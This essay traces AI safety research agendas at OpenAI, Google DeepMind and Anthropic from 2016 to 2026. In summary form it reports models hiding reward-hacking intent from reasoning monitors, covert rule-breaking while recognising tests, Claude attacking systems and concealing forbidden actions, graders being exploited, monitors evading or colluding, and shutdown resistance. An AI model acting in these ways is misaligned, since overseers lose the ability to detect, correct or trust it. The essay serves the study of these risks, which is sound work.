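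*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which covers the field up to 2026, reports that the number of arXiv papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and the number on mechanistic interpretability from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. It also reports that philosophical and strategic work fell from 67% of the field's recorded events (such as publications, grants and new organisations) in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. But the early period has only nine events, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly its author searched each period. Papers on agent foundations also kept appearing on arXiv after the subject had almost disappeared from the list of events.

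Two series that cover only the labs' work go back to the 2010s, both for OpenAI. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts since 2021, and 233 Google DeepMind papers since 2023. A language model judged from each title whether the post or paper was about safety. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic.

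The fall at Anthropic may not be real. In the online discussion of the count, one commenter pointed out that it missed many of the company's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment blog. Another said that labs seldom publish research that would help competitors improve their best models, so safety can make up a larger share of a lab's publications than of its work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its publications.

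Even an accurate figure for the share of a lab's posts that concern safety wouldn't measure diversity, because those posts could all be about RLHF or cover ten subjects. Sorting OpenAI's posts by topic wouldn't help much either, since there are only about six a year and not all of them concern safety.

The other series comes from *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), which counts words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. "Alignment" and related terms appeared at most five times a year before 2022 and 57 times in 2022. "Safe" and "safety" went from 13 mentions in 2016 to 121 in 2019, dropped to 24 in 2021, and reached 687 in 2024. These are raw totals, so some of the growth may come from OpenAI publishing more text.

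The phrases around the words are more informative. In 2019, "safety" often appeared in connection with Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing whether a system can avoid doing dangerous things while it learns. By 2023 and 2024 it appeared in phrases about risk and company committees, and by 2025 in phrases about checks and testing. OpenAI evidently changed how it used the word, which fits the critics' view that its interests moved towards the needs of managing products. But a company that sells products will write more about committees and testing whatever its researchers are doing.

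Word counts can also mislead when a word's meaning shifts. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024. In 2017 it was mostly a reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to choose its actions. By 2024 it increasingly meant rules for people and companies. Someone who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's interest in such rules had hardly changed.

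The most promising source for a baseline may be the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. It covers research from 2016 to 2020 and compares organisations by collaboration, citations and type of publication, but not by topic. After deciding whether to select work by its motive or its content, a researcher could sort the labs' entries into the same categories as their recent papers. The early sample would be small, and it couldn't include Anthropic, which didn't exist yet. But the comparison would directly test whether DeepMind and OpenAI worked on a wider range of safety topics in the late 2010s than they do now.

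## What the labs said they would work on, 2016 to 2026

The labs' research agendas go back further than the counts of their safety papers by topic. The first major agenda appeared in 2016, six years before the period that Delaney and colleagues covered. An agenda also describes a method and the reason to expect it to help, so it can show that two labs working on the same topics have different plans.

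However, agendas contain only what a company was willing to publish. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls, in a reply to Ngo's history of the labs, *What just happened?*, that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. The safety team could publish more freely only after months of internal advocacy. DeepMind's early documents may therefore understate how much its researchers worried about catastrophe.

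### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper illustrates five problems with a cleaning robot that learns by reinforcement, doing more of whatever earns it reward. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, which is a harmful side effect. If it earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it might shut off its cameras, which is reward hacking. Its owner can't tell it what to do with every object on the floor, so it must learn from occasional guidance, which is the problem of scalable oversight. It might push a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying things out, so it needs a way to explore safely. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory, a problem known as distributional shift.

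The paper proposed experiments on each problem. In one on scalable oversight, an agent would see its reward on only a small share of its attempts but would have to do well on all of them.

DeepMind had a similar list. Its *AI Safety Gridworlds*, from 2017, included four of the five problems, all but scalable oversight, and tested agents on them in simple grids. In one test, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly, but a hidden score also subtracts points for the stuck box. Two standard learning algorithms failed to solve the tests satisfactorily.

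In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind sorted AI safety problems into three groups. Specification means giving a system the right goal, robustness means keeping it working in unexpected conditions or under attack, and assurance means being able to monitor and control it while it runs. They put interpretability and off-switches under assurance.

### Three ways to supervise a stronger system

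Also in 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two debaters before a judge. If an argument rests on two claims, each of those rests on two more, and so on for twenty levels, the bottom level has over a million claims, too many to check. In a debate, the opponent picks the weaker claim at each level, so the judge follows only one path of twenty steps. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an enormous amount of time.

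In OpenAI's first debate experiment, an image classifier acted as the judge and had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% of the time when two debaters took turns revealing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. This showed that debate could work with a simple judge, but a person may be easier to mislead with words than a classifier is with pixels.

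Iterated amplification, from Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, splits a hard question into easier ones. A person answers it with the help of several copies of a model, each of which handles one part. A new model then learns to give the same answer directly, and the person uses copies of this new model on harder questions:

Mₙ₊₁ = distil(amplify(H, Mₙ)),

where H is the person and Mₙ is the model after n rounds. In one test, a network had to work out where an object would end up after someone repeated the same shuffle up to 64 times. The training never supplied the answers for long sequences. It used only the rule that 64 shuffles are the same as 32 shuffles followed by another 32, and so on down to one. The network learned the task, but a simple program played the part of the person, and the puzzle was one that splits neatly.

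Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, which starts with RLHF and then uses the trained agents to help people judge the next agent. For example, a person training an agent to write fantasy novels may not have time to read hundreds of drafts. Separate assistants could summarise the plot, check the prose and look for inconsistencies in the characters to help the person rate each draft. Those ratings would then train the writing agent. The paper reported no new experiments.

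The three methods differ mainly in how the AI learns. Debate trains models to win arguments, amplification trains a model by imitation, and recursive reward modelling trains an agent to earn high ratings, so they could fail in different ways. Debate fails if lies are more persuasive than corrections. Amplification fails if a problem can't be split or if small errors build up. Recursive reward modelling fails if judging a task is as hard as doing it, or if the assistants make the same mistake.

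But in all three proposals, a person judges something simple with help from AI, and the designers hope that this is enough to control something complicated. Ngo calls them "maybe-probably-equivalent". The OpenAI proposals also shared two authors. Counting three competing approaches in 2018 therefore overstates the variety that the labs later lost. The proposals differed more from the work on side effects, exploration and off-switches, which didn't depend on an AI helping a person to judge, than they did from each other.

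### Plans for language models

By 2022 OpenAI planned to use AI to help align AI. *Our approach to alignment research*, by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, described three stages. OpenAI would first train models with human feedback, then train models to help people give better feedback, and finally train models to do alignment research. Some early evidence supported the second stage. People found about 50% more flaws in a summary when a model had written criticisms of it.

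In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to carry out the third stage. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human, search its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models.

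One of the team's first experiments used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors. Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which were often wrong. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

recovered share = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a score on the task and the ceiling is what GPT-4 achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, with a method that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. So a strong model can learn more than its supervisor knows, but the student still fell short of its ceiling.

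OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year plan.

Anthropic was unsure how hard alignment would be, so it wanted research that would be useful whether safety proved easy or extremely difficult. If it was easy, better supervision might be enough, but if it was very hard, the most useful result might be proof that existing methods don't work. In *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023, Anthropic expected AI to keep improving as companies used more computing power, which had been growing tenfold a year for the largest models. An accompanying summary, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, named four favourite research areas: scaling supervision, mechanistic interpretability, rewarding good reasoning as well as good results, and finding out how models generalise.

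Both labs now wanted to supervise language models with help from other models, and both planned to study how these models work internally. OpenAI concentrated on one approach, building an automated researcher, while Anthropic pursued several.

### The agendas of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic asked its alignment researchers which problems they considered important. The result, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, covers evaluation, model cognition, control, scalable oversight, robustness and unlearning.

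Its section on oversight restates the 2018 problem more precisely. Let R be the reward that fallible people give and R* the reward they would give if they made no mistakes. A capable model may learn to predict the mistakes, R − R*, and exploit them, like a student who knows which wrong answers the teacher will mark as right. One remedy, very close to recursive reward modelling, is to use assistants trained on R to produce a better reward R′, then repeat. Another is the Superalignment team's method of training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. Anthropic's list therefore includes ideas that researchers at the other two labs developed first.

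The section on AI control instead covers how a company could use a model safely even if the model were trying to cause harm. A second, trusted model could monitor its actions, or a probe could monitor its internal activity. Anthropic warns that the monitor may fail in exactly the cases where the model misbehaves, because the model has tricked it or is working with it.

Google DeepMind's agenda has a similar structure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Rohin Shah and colleagues in April 2025, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Its first defence against misalignment is to train a model well, with AI helping people to judge the model's work, and this still includes debate. Its second is to limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as a company might with an employee who may be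 working against it.

OpenAI has no equivalent document. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it published in March 2025, sets out principles such as using several layers of defence and keeping people in control, but doesn't say which technical problems come first. Arb Research found several safety teams at OpenAI in 2025 but no named successor to Superalignment.

OpenAI's 2025 papers give a better idea of its plans. Bowen Baker and colleagues used one model to detect another's cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing its intentions in that reasoning. Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult written rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, though part of the drop may have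 occurred because the model recognised it was being tested.

Anthropic's most recent documents concentrate on faults in current models. Its *Alignment* page, in late 2026, divides the team's work into training Claude and testing it, and leads with a report on unintended actions during tests and internal use. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) instead lists goals with deadlines. In February 2026 the company set out to build a system that could find as many ways around its weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It met the goal in October, almost three months early. That work concerns misuse, but a research agenda with deadlines would make it much easier to tell whether a lab had dropped a subject.

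Two subjects that were almost absent from the labs' papers in Delaney and colleagues' count now have teams.

| Subject | Lab papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Later teams and work |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 1 | Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Anthropic's Control team, Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team |
| Unlearning | 2 | Anthropic's research on knowledge that can be switched off, but no team of that name |
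| Multi-agent safety | 0 | No team of that name at any of the three labs |

The team names come from Arb Research, which doesn't give the size of each team. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists more recent work on control, including a collection of records designed to evade AI monitors and a method for testing safeguards against models that deliberately do poor alignment research.

Model organisms also show how far papers can lag behind plans. In July 2023, the Superalignment team promised to train misaligned models, and in January 2024, Anthropic set up its stress-testing team. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on model organisms for the period that includes both dates.

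### What narrowed and what widened

| Agenda | Problem | Method | Model studied | Supervisor relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Accidents caused by poor rewards, scarce guidance and unsafe learning | Experiments on five separate problems | Reinforcement learning agents | A reward function, with occasional human guidance |
| DeepMind's three-part scheme, 2018 | Wrong goals, unexpected conditions, loss of control | Test environments, monitoring, off-switches | Agents in simple simulations | Designers and human operators |
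| Debate, OpenAI, 2018 | Tasks too hard for people to judge | Two AIs argue | Small image models | A judge who hears both sides |
| Iterated amplification, OpenAI, 2018 | Tasks too hard for people to judge | Split questions, then imitate the answers | Small networks solving puzzles | A person helped by copies of the model |
| Recursive reward modelling, DeepMind, 2018 | Tasks too hard for people to judge | Learn from ratings, with agents helping the rater | Reinforcement learning agents | A person helped by earlier agents |
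| OpenAI's plans, 2022–2023 | AI more capable than its supervisors | Human feedback, AI criticism, automated research | Language models | People helped by AI, then AI researchers |
| Anthropic's *Core views*, 2023 | Alignment of unknown difficulty | A spread of methods, including interpretability | Language models | People helped by AI, with checks on internals |
| Anthropic's recommendations, 2025 | Catastrophe from future AI, including hidden misalignment | Evaluation, control, oversight, interpretability, robustness | Language models | People helped by AI, plus separate monitors |
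| Google DeepMind's approach, 2025 | Misuse and misalignment | Better oversight, robust training, monitoring, limited access | Language models and agents built on them | People helped by AI, plus separate monitors |
| OpenAI's statements and papers, 2025 | Misuse and misbehaviour | Written rules, monitoring of reasoning, stress tests | Language models that reason in words | People who write the rules, AI graders and monitors |
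| Anthropic's alignment and interpretability pages, late 2026 | Misbehaviour in current models | Alignment training, tests, investigations | Claude models | People helped by AI, with checks on internals |

The range of models that the labs study has narrowed the most. In the late 2010s, their researchers ran experiments on simulated agents, image classifiers and small networks that solved puzzles. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls a team there that trained virtual characters in simulated worlds because it believed an AI would need some kind of body to become generally intelligent. Since 2022, the agendas have been nearly all about large language models. The labs have a good reason to focus on these systems, since they now sell them. But if a different kind of AI overtook large language models, all three labs would have to learn at the same time which of their methods still worked.

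The list of problems has grown to include deliberate deception, sabotage, colluding monitors and misleading written reasoning as separate research subjects. Side effects and safe exploration have no headings in Anthropic's 2025 list, but researchers may now study them under other names, and Anthropic's 2026 report on unintended actions could cover both. For example, a software agent that deletes someone's files while completing a task causes a harmful side effect, just like the robot that breaks the vase.

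Each lab's range of methods has widened, and the labs' research agendas have become more alike. All three now study oversight, interpretability, monitoring, robustness and evaluation. They still differ in that Google DeepMind has a group working on the theory of incentives, while Anthropic has teams for Claude's character and model welfare.

The labs have converged most clearly on using AI to supervise AI. Other labs have also taken up OpenAI's 2022 plan to automate alignment research. Google DeepMind had a team working on it by 2025, and Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends a version in which each generation of models helps make the next one safe. The main exception to this trust in AI is control research, which assumes that the model may be hostile, although it often uses a weaker AI to monitor that model.

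The narrowing of models is the most certain of these findings. The widening of problems and methods is less certain because the agendas differ so much in length and purpose. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper is well over a hundred pages long and can cover far more topics than a blog post from 2018. Anthropic collected its list from individual researchers and says it lacks the capacity to pursue many of the directions itself.

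### Interpretability: the same topic, different methods

Two labs can work on the same topic for years while their methods diverge and then converge again, as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's did in interpretability.

In 2024 both labs put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders. A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the list as a sum of a few meaningful parts:

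x ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where x is the internal activity, each dᵢ is a pattern from a large learned dictionary, and fᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the sum match x closely while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero. Ideally, one pattern might stand for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for an insult, so that a researcher could read off what the model was representing.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team kept improving its scores for reconstructing the model's activity during the first half of 2024, but that he doesn't think he learned much. The team then began to ask whether the technique was useful for anything. In one test, it tried to detect harmful requests. A simple probe, which adds up the numbers in x with learned weights, worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request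 that weren't in its training data. Probes built on a few of the autoencoder's patterns did worse, especially on those new kinds of request. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) set out a new strategy that dropped the goal of fully reverse-engineering a model. The researchers planned to choose a specific safety problem, try simple tools first, and measure progress by whether they solved the problem.

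Anthropic took longer to change course. In 2025 it published circuit tracing, a method for following the steps a model takes between a question and an answer. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a Claude model first represented "Texas" and then "Austin". When researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This was good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, but it explained only one answer. In an essay that year, Amodei argued that looking inside models might let companies block all jailbreaks systematically, whereas filters stop only those already found.

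So by the end of 2025 the two labs were working on the same topic with quite different methods. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people across the field worked in the new style, while its companion page *Reverse engineering* (2025) estimates that 100 to 200 worked in the older one. The division didn't follow company lines exactly. In an Anthropic study in the pragmatic style, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the secret goal of exploiting errors in the system that graded it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded, some with help from sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's alignment researchers also recommended simple probes in their 2025 list, as a less ambitious alternative to understanding how a model thinks.

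In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the connection weights were zero. They wanted models that would be simpler to understand, whereas most researchers try to work out what is happening inside an existing model. The new models were much less capable than ordinary models of the same size, so the method is far from ready for products.

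A year later Anthropic's plans had moved closer to Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside models, but now puts more weight on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The two labs changed direction for partly different reasons. Google DeepMind's team was disappointed by a tool, while Lindsey gives more weight to changes in the models. Claude has attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs to find out why. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are becoming less reliable, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in its own models. Lindsey also says that training meant to shape Claude's character often changes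 its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and the team wants to understand why.

The labs' aims have therefore converged more than their tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) from June show that the lab was still developing sparse autoencoders. It has also introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words. To do this, the lens calculates how small changes in the activity would affect the model's later output, averaged over many pieces of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activity into groups and, in effect, ignored the groups that gave poor translations, which made the lens better at revealing intermediate steps such as "Texas".

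Both labs worked on interpretability from 2024 to 2026, so a count of topics would have shown no change, even though their methods diverged and then partly converged. For the question of monoculture, the tools matter more than the shared aim, because if probes miss a certain kind of deception, a lens that works differently might still find it. But if both labs judge every tool by its usefulness on today's models, neither has much reason to develop one that would be useful only on much more capable models. That work would be left mostly to the 100 to 200 reverse engineers, many of them outside the labs.

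### Ngo's account of the change

In *What just happened?*, Ngo tries to explain how the agendas of 2018 turned into those of today. He begins with Christiano's prediction of "prosaic AGI", a general AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks events have supported this prediction. But he argues that Christiano treated "understanding intelligence" and aligning such systems as alternatives, which left no place for theorists who wanted to use a deeper understanding of intelligence to align ordinary neural networks.

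In Ngo's account, the work done by supporters of the oversight proposals then diverged from the proposals themselves. RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling, but researchers at OpenAI applied it to larger and larger language models, which led to ChatGPT. Irving moved to DeepMind and started its first large language model, Gopher, then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo writes that the "next thing" after RLHF "never came", and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the supervision to AI.

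He calls the result "pragmatic alignment", meaning a community that accepted almost any argument that a project would have good consequences and almost never challenged people who misused such arguments. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could search the web. Its supporters presented it as alignment research because a model that can look things up might be more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

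Ngo's claim that nothing came after RLHF is too strong. Google DeepMind still runs debate experiments, and Ngo says in a footnote that debate has produced substantial theoretical results. Whether Anthropic's methods count as scalable oversight depends on whether an AI grader that follows written principles is a new way to supervise or a cheaper form of the old one. Ngo's claim fits OpenAI better. He knows of only two attempts there at more principled oversight research and says neither got far.

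Marks, who reads the same history differently, replied that researchers should study a simple method thoroughly before a complicated one. For example, if a debate experiment works and nobody has tried RLHF on the same task, the improvement might come from the human ratings rather than the debate. He also thinks tests on practical problems are a good way to tell real progress from illusions, and he doubts that Ngo or anyone else can reliably recognise real progress by argument alone. He concedes that much alignment work made AI more commercially valuable, but thinks Ngo has hardly counted the benefits, such as models that write out their reasoning and mostly refrain from causing harm.

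Ngo and Marks disagree most about how to judge a research plan. Ngo distrusts any estimate of what would have happened without a project, because people can always imagine a version in which their own work helped. Marks thinks nobody can decide whether a project was worthwhile without such estimates.

In other replies, readers questioned factual claims in Ngo's account. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. Ngo disagrees, citing an OpenAI experiment in which raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger trained without it. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that the smaller model had probably adapted to those particular raters' tastes, and Ngo accepted that this could greatly reduce the effect. He also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to delay a paper on how models improve with scale, after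 a reader reported that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a severe critic of the labs, praised an early OpenAI paper that used human feedback to train a model to write summaries. He liked it because the researchers had predicted that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, then measured where it did. Ngo called Yudkowsky's praise surprising, and said it moved him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

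Researchers inside the labs also disagreed more than their publications suggest. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed scaling up language models at OpenAI while Irving supported it. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team wrote that he had told everyone involved in WebGPT that their safety argument was poor. None of this appears in OpenAI's agendas, so a shared public plan is weak evidence that the people behind it all agreed.

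## What the agendas take for granted

A reader can often find a method's unstated assumptions by asking what must be true for it to succeed. Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, and monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is really doing.

The next step is to suppose that the assumption is false and ask how much of the method would still work. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would catch almost nothing if that reasoning became thoroughly misleading, so monitoring depends almost completely on its assumption. RLHF depends less on good human judgement, because it would still work for short answers even if people couldn't judge long computer programs.

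Two readers can reach different conclusions about the same agenda, so a proper study would have several people code every agenda separately and report how often they agreed. A simple percentage can make the agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders read 50 agendas and decide whether each one assumes that people can recognise a good answer. Each coder says yes to 40 agendas, and they give the same answer for 40 of the 50, or 80%. But two people who said yes to 80% of agendas at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

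κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. Here it is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, which is much less impressive than 80%.

No known study has done this for the labs' agendas. The closest is the yearly "Shallow review" of technical AI safety, published in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

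### How the Shallow review codes an agenda

*Shallow review of technical AI safety* catalogues active agendas across the whole field. The 2025 edition, from Arb Research, has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, partly because the team looked harder. Each entry usually gives a "theory of change", the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer. The 2024 edition added three codes.

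| Code | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | What kind of work is it? | Engineering (adjusting a model's outputs), behavioural (studying how outputs depend on inputs), cognitive (studying the algorithms inside), or maths and philosophy |
| Target case | How hard a version of the alignment problem is it built for? | Average, pessimistic or worst |
| Problems | What would it help to solve if it succeeded? | Any of 13 problems |

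In the average case, which the reviewers also call optimistic, models reason honestly in words and cannot easily deceive anyone without practice. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive from the start, hide messages in ordinary text and interfere with their own training. The pessimistic case covers everything between these two.

The reviewers took the idea of a target case from Ngo but changed its meaning. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo contrasts improving a model's average performance with preventing its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. Someone who looks for one-in-a-million failures is doing worst-case work in Ngo's sense, even if she expects alignment to be fairly easy. The reviewers, however, could classify her work as "average".

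The reviewers describe the problem codes as their "best guess". According to *Methodology*, the 2025 team divided about 70 agendas among its members, then asked ten friends to review the draft and fifty researchers to check the parts they knew best. The team spent about two hours on each entry and published no measure of agreement between coders.

Some researchers disagreed with how their agendas were coded. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, rejected the problem assigned to his agenda and said that its target case was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". The reviewers changed both codes.

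Comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions gives a rough idea of how stable the codes are. Eighteen agendas can be matched fairly clearly across the two editions and have problems listed in both. The table shows how often the reviewers assigned each of the three most common problems to these agendas.

| Problem | Both years | Only 2024 | Only 2025 | Neither year | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.22 |
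| Human values are hard to specify | 7 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.67 |
| AI could deceive its human supervisors | 7 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0.67 |

Eighteen agendas are too few for precise figures, but the code for misgeneralisation looks the least reliable. Work on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network really carries out a particular algorithm, was coded under the other two problems in 2024 and under misgeneralisation alone in 2025. Over the same period, the code for research on AI that settles for a good enough result instead of maximising changed from misgeneralisation to specifying values.

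Some target cases changed too. Sparse autoencoders and red-teaming went from "pessimistic" to "average", while reverse engineering went from "pessimistic" to "worst". Debate and control stayed at "worst". Some of these agendas may themselves have changed over the year, which would make the coding look less consistent than it was. But the 2025 team started from the previous year's list, so two teams working independently would probably have agreed less.

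### Which problems the agendas address

The 13 problems come from a 2023 list by the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. Arb Research calls them "orthodox" problems and says that each is a core challenge or assumption in one view of the field. A researcher with a different view might leave some out or add others.

An agenda can be assigned to several problems, so the 2025 edition has 128 assignments. The "lab-linked" column covers 33 agendas whose entries list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or frontier labs in general among the funders.

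| Problem | All agendas | Lab-linked | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals learned in training misgeneralise to new situations | 29 | 13 | 16 |
| AI could deceive its human supervisors | 26 | 17 | 9 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| AI could hack the software that supervises it | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| A contained AI could escape | 8 | 6 | 2 |
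| AI resists shutdown or correction (the corrigibility problem) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Catastrophe must be prevented fairly | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| People can't bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Humanlike minds may still be unsafe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Someone else could release an unsafe AI first | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The necessary plans may be too complex for people to understand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
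| Total | 128 | 70 | 58 |

The three largest problems make up 79 of the 128 assignments, or 62%. The share is 64% for the lab-linked agendas and 59% for the others, a difference too small to mean anything given how much the codes changed between editions.

Lab-linked agendas and the others differ more on the smaller problems. Lab-linked agendas account for 10 of the 13 assignments for hacked supervisors and 6 of the 8 for escape, while the others account for 5 of the 6 for corrigibility and 6 of the 8 for power-seeking. This fits the critics' view that the labs prefer practical safeguards to theory, since much of the outside work on corrigibility and power-seeking consists of proofs about what any capable agent would do.

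Outside groups such as the Meaning Alignment Institute carry out the one lab-linked agenda on corrigibility, which aims to align AI with people's institutions and practices. OpenAI is among the funders. But Google DeepMind researchers did publish a study in 2025 of why models resist shutdown, and asked whether the cause was self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. Arb Research lists the study among the company's outputs, so a count of agendas misses it.

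If the labs have no separate programme on corrigibility, their researchers may be assuming that a model which follows instructions well will also accept being switched off. Some outside researchers work on corrigibility because they think that assumption is false. Lab researchers may instead expect models to resist and plan to contain them with monitors and limited access, which would produce the same result in the table.

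The zero in the last row of problems is less significant than it looks, because the 2024 reviewers said that this problem was largely outside the scope of their review. They also said that three other problems (preventing catastrophe fairly, dangerous AI and unsafe rivals) would appear only rarely and with large margins of error. Debate might also help with the problem in the last row, but the reviewers assigned debate to deception and values.

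Identifying lab research by its funders also causes errors in both directions. Some lab-linked work happens at universities, while reverse engineering counts as outside work even though its listed researchers include Chris Olah of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI. Counting reverse engineering as lab work would raise the labs' share for the three largest problems only from 64% to 65%.

Counting agendas instead of people creates a bigger distortion. The agendas that the labs help fund cover every level of difficulty. Some are aimed at the average case, such as safeguards that filter a model's inputs and outputs and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Others are aimed at the worst case, such as debate and finding out what a deceptive model really knows. But far more people work on the average case. Arb Research estimates that safeguards, red-teaming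 and capability evaluations each employ over 100 people across the field, compared with 5 to 50 for control and 20 to 40 for extracting a model's hidden knowledge. Post-training teams employ more than 500 people, who work on methods that the reviewers also consider suited to the average case.

### The example of iterative alignment

The reviewers use "iterative alignment" to describe the work of those post-training teams, which adjust a model's outputs by RLHF and similar methods, see what goes wrong, and adjust again. The 2024 reviewers dropped the older term "prosaic alignment" because they thought the people doing this work should be able to endorse its name. They labelled the agenda's theory of change "imputed", so the following assumptions are the reviewers' reconstruction, and no lab has endorsed them as a list.

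| Ascribed assumption | Would the labs accept it? |
|---|---|
| Language models don't seem very dangerous | Less and less, since Claude has attacked real computer systems |
| Language models might lead to AGI | Yes, their agendas since 2022 are nearly all about such models |
| AI progress is generally smooth | Mostly, since gradual improvement of safeguards depends on it |
| Alignment is easier than the dangerous capabilities | Disputed, as Anthropic plans for alignment being extremely hard |
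| Training doesn't produce hidden planners with their own goals | Not safely, as Anthropic has built such a model to practise finding its goal |
| Models can't deceive skilfully without practice | Perhaps for now, and all three labs support tests for scheming |
| Models learn roughly human concepts | Probably, though mainly as something to test |
| Models don't contain simulated characters with dangerous aims | Unclear, but Anthropic has a team for Claude's character |
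| Errors in the ratings still leave human preferences learnable | Partly, since Anthropic warns that models may learn the errors |
| Good behaviour needs only a superficial change to the model | Doubtful, as training often changes Claude only in narrow contexts |
| Training for good behaviour also prevents bad behaviour | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| A model's thoughts are partly readable | Yes for some models, but monitoring is becoming less reliable |

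The labs would not accept several of these assumptions as permanent facts. Boaz Barak of OpenAI begins *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) with the claim that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". This is hard to reconcile with a belief that ordinary product training will take care of it, though he was giving his own opinion and not his employer's.

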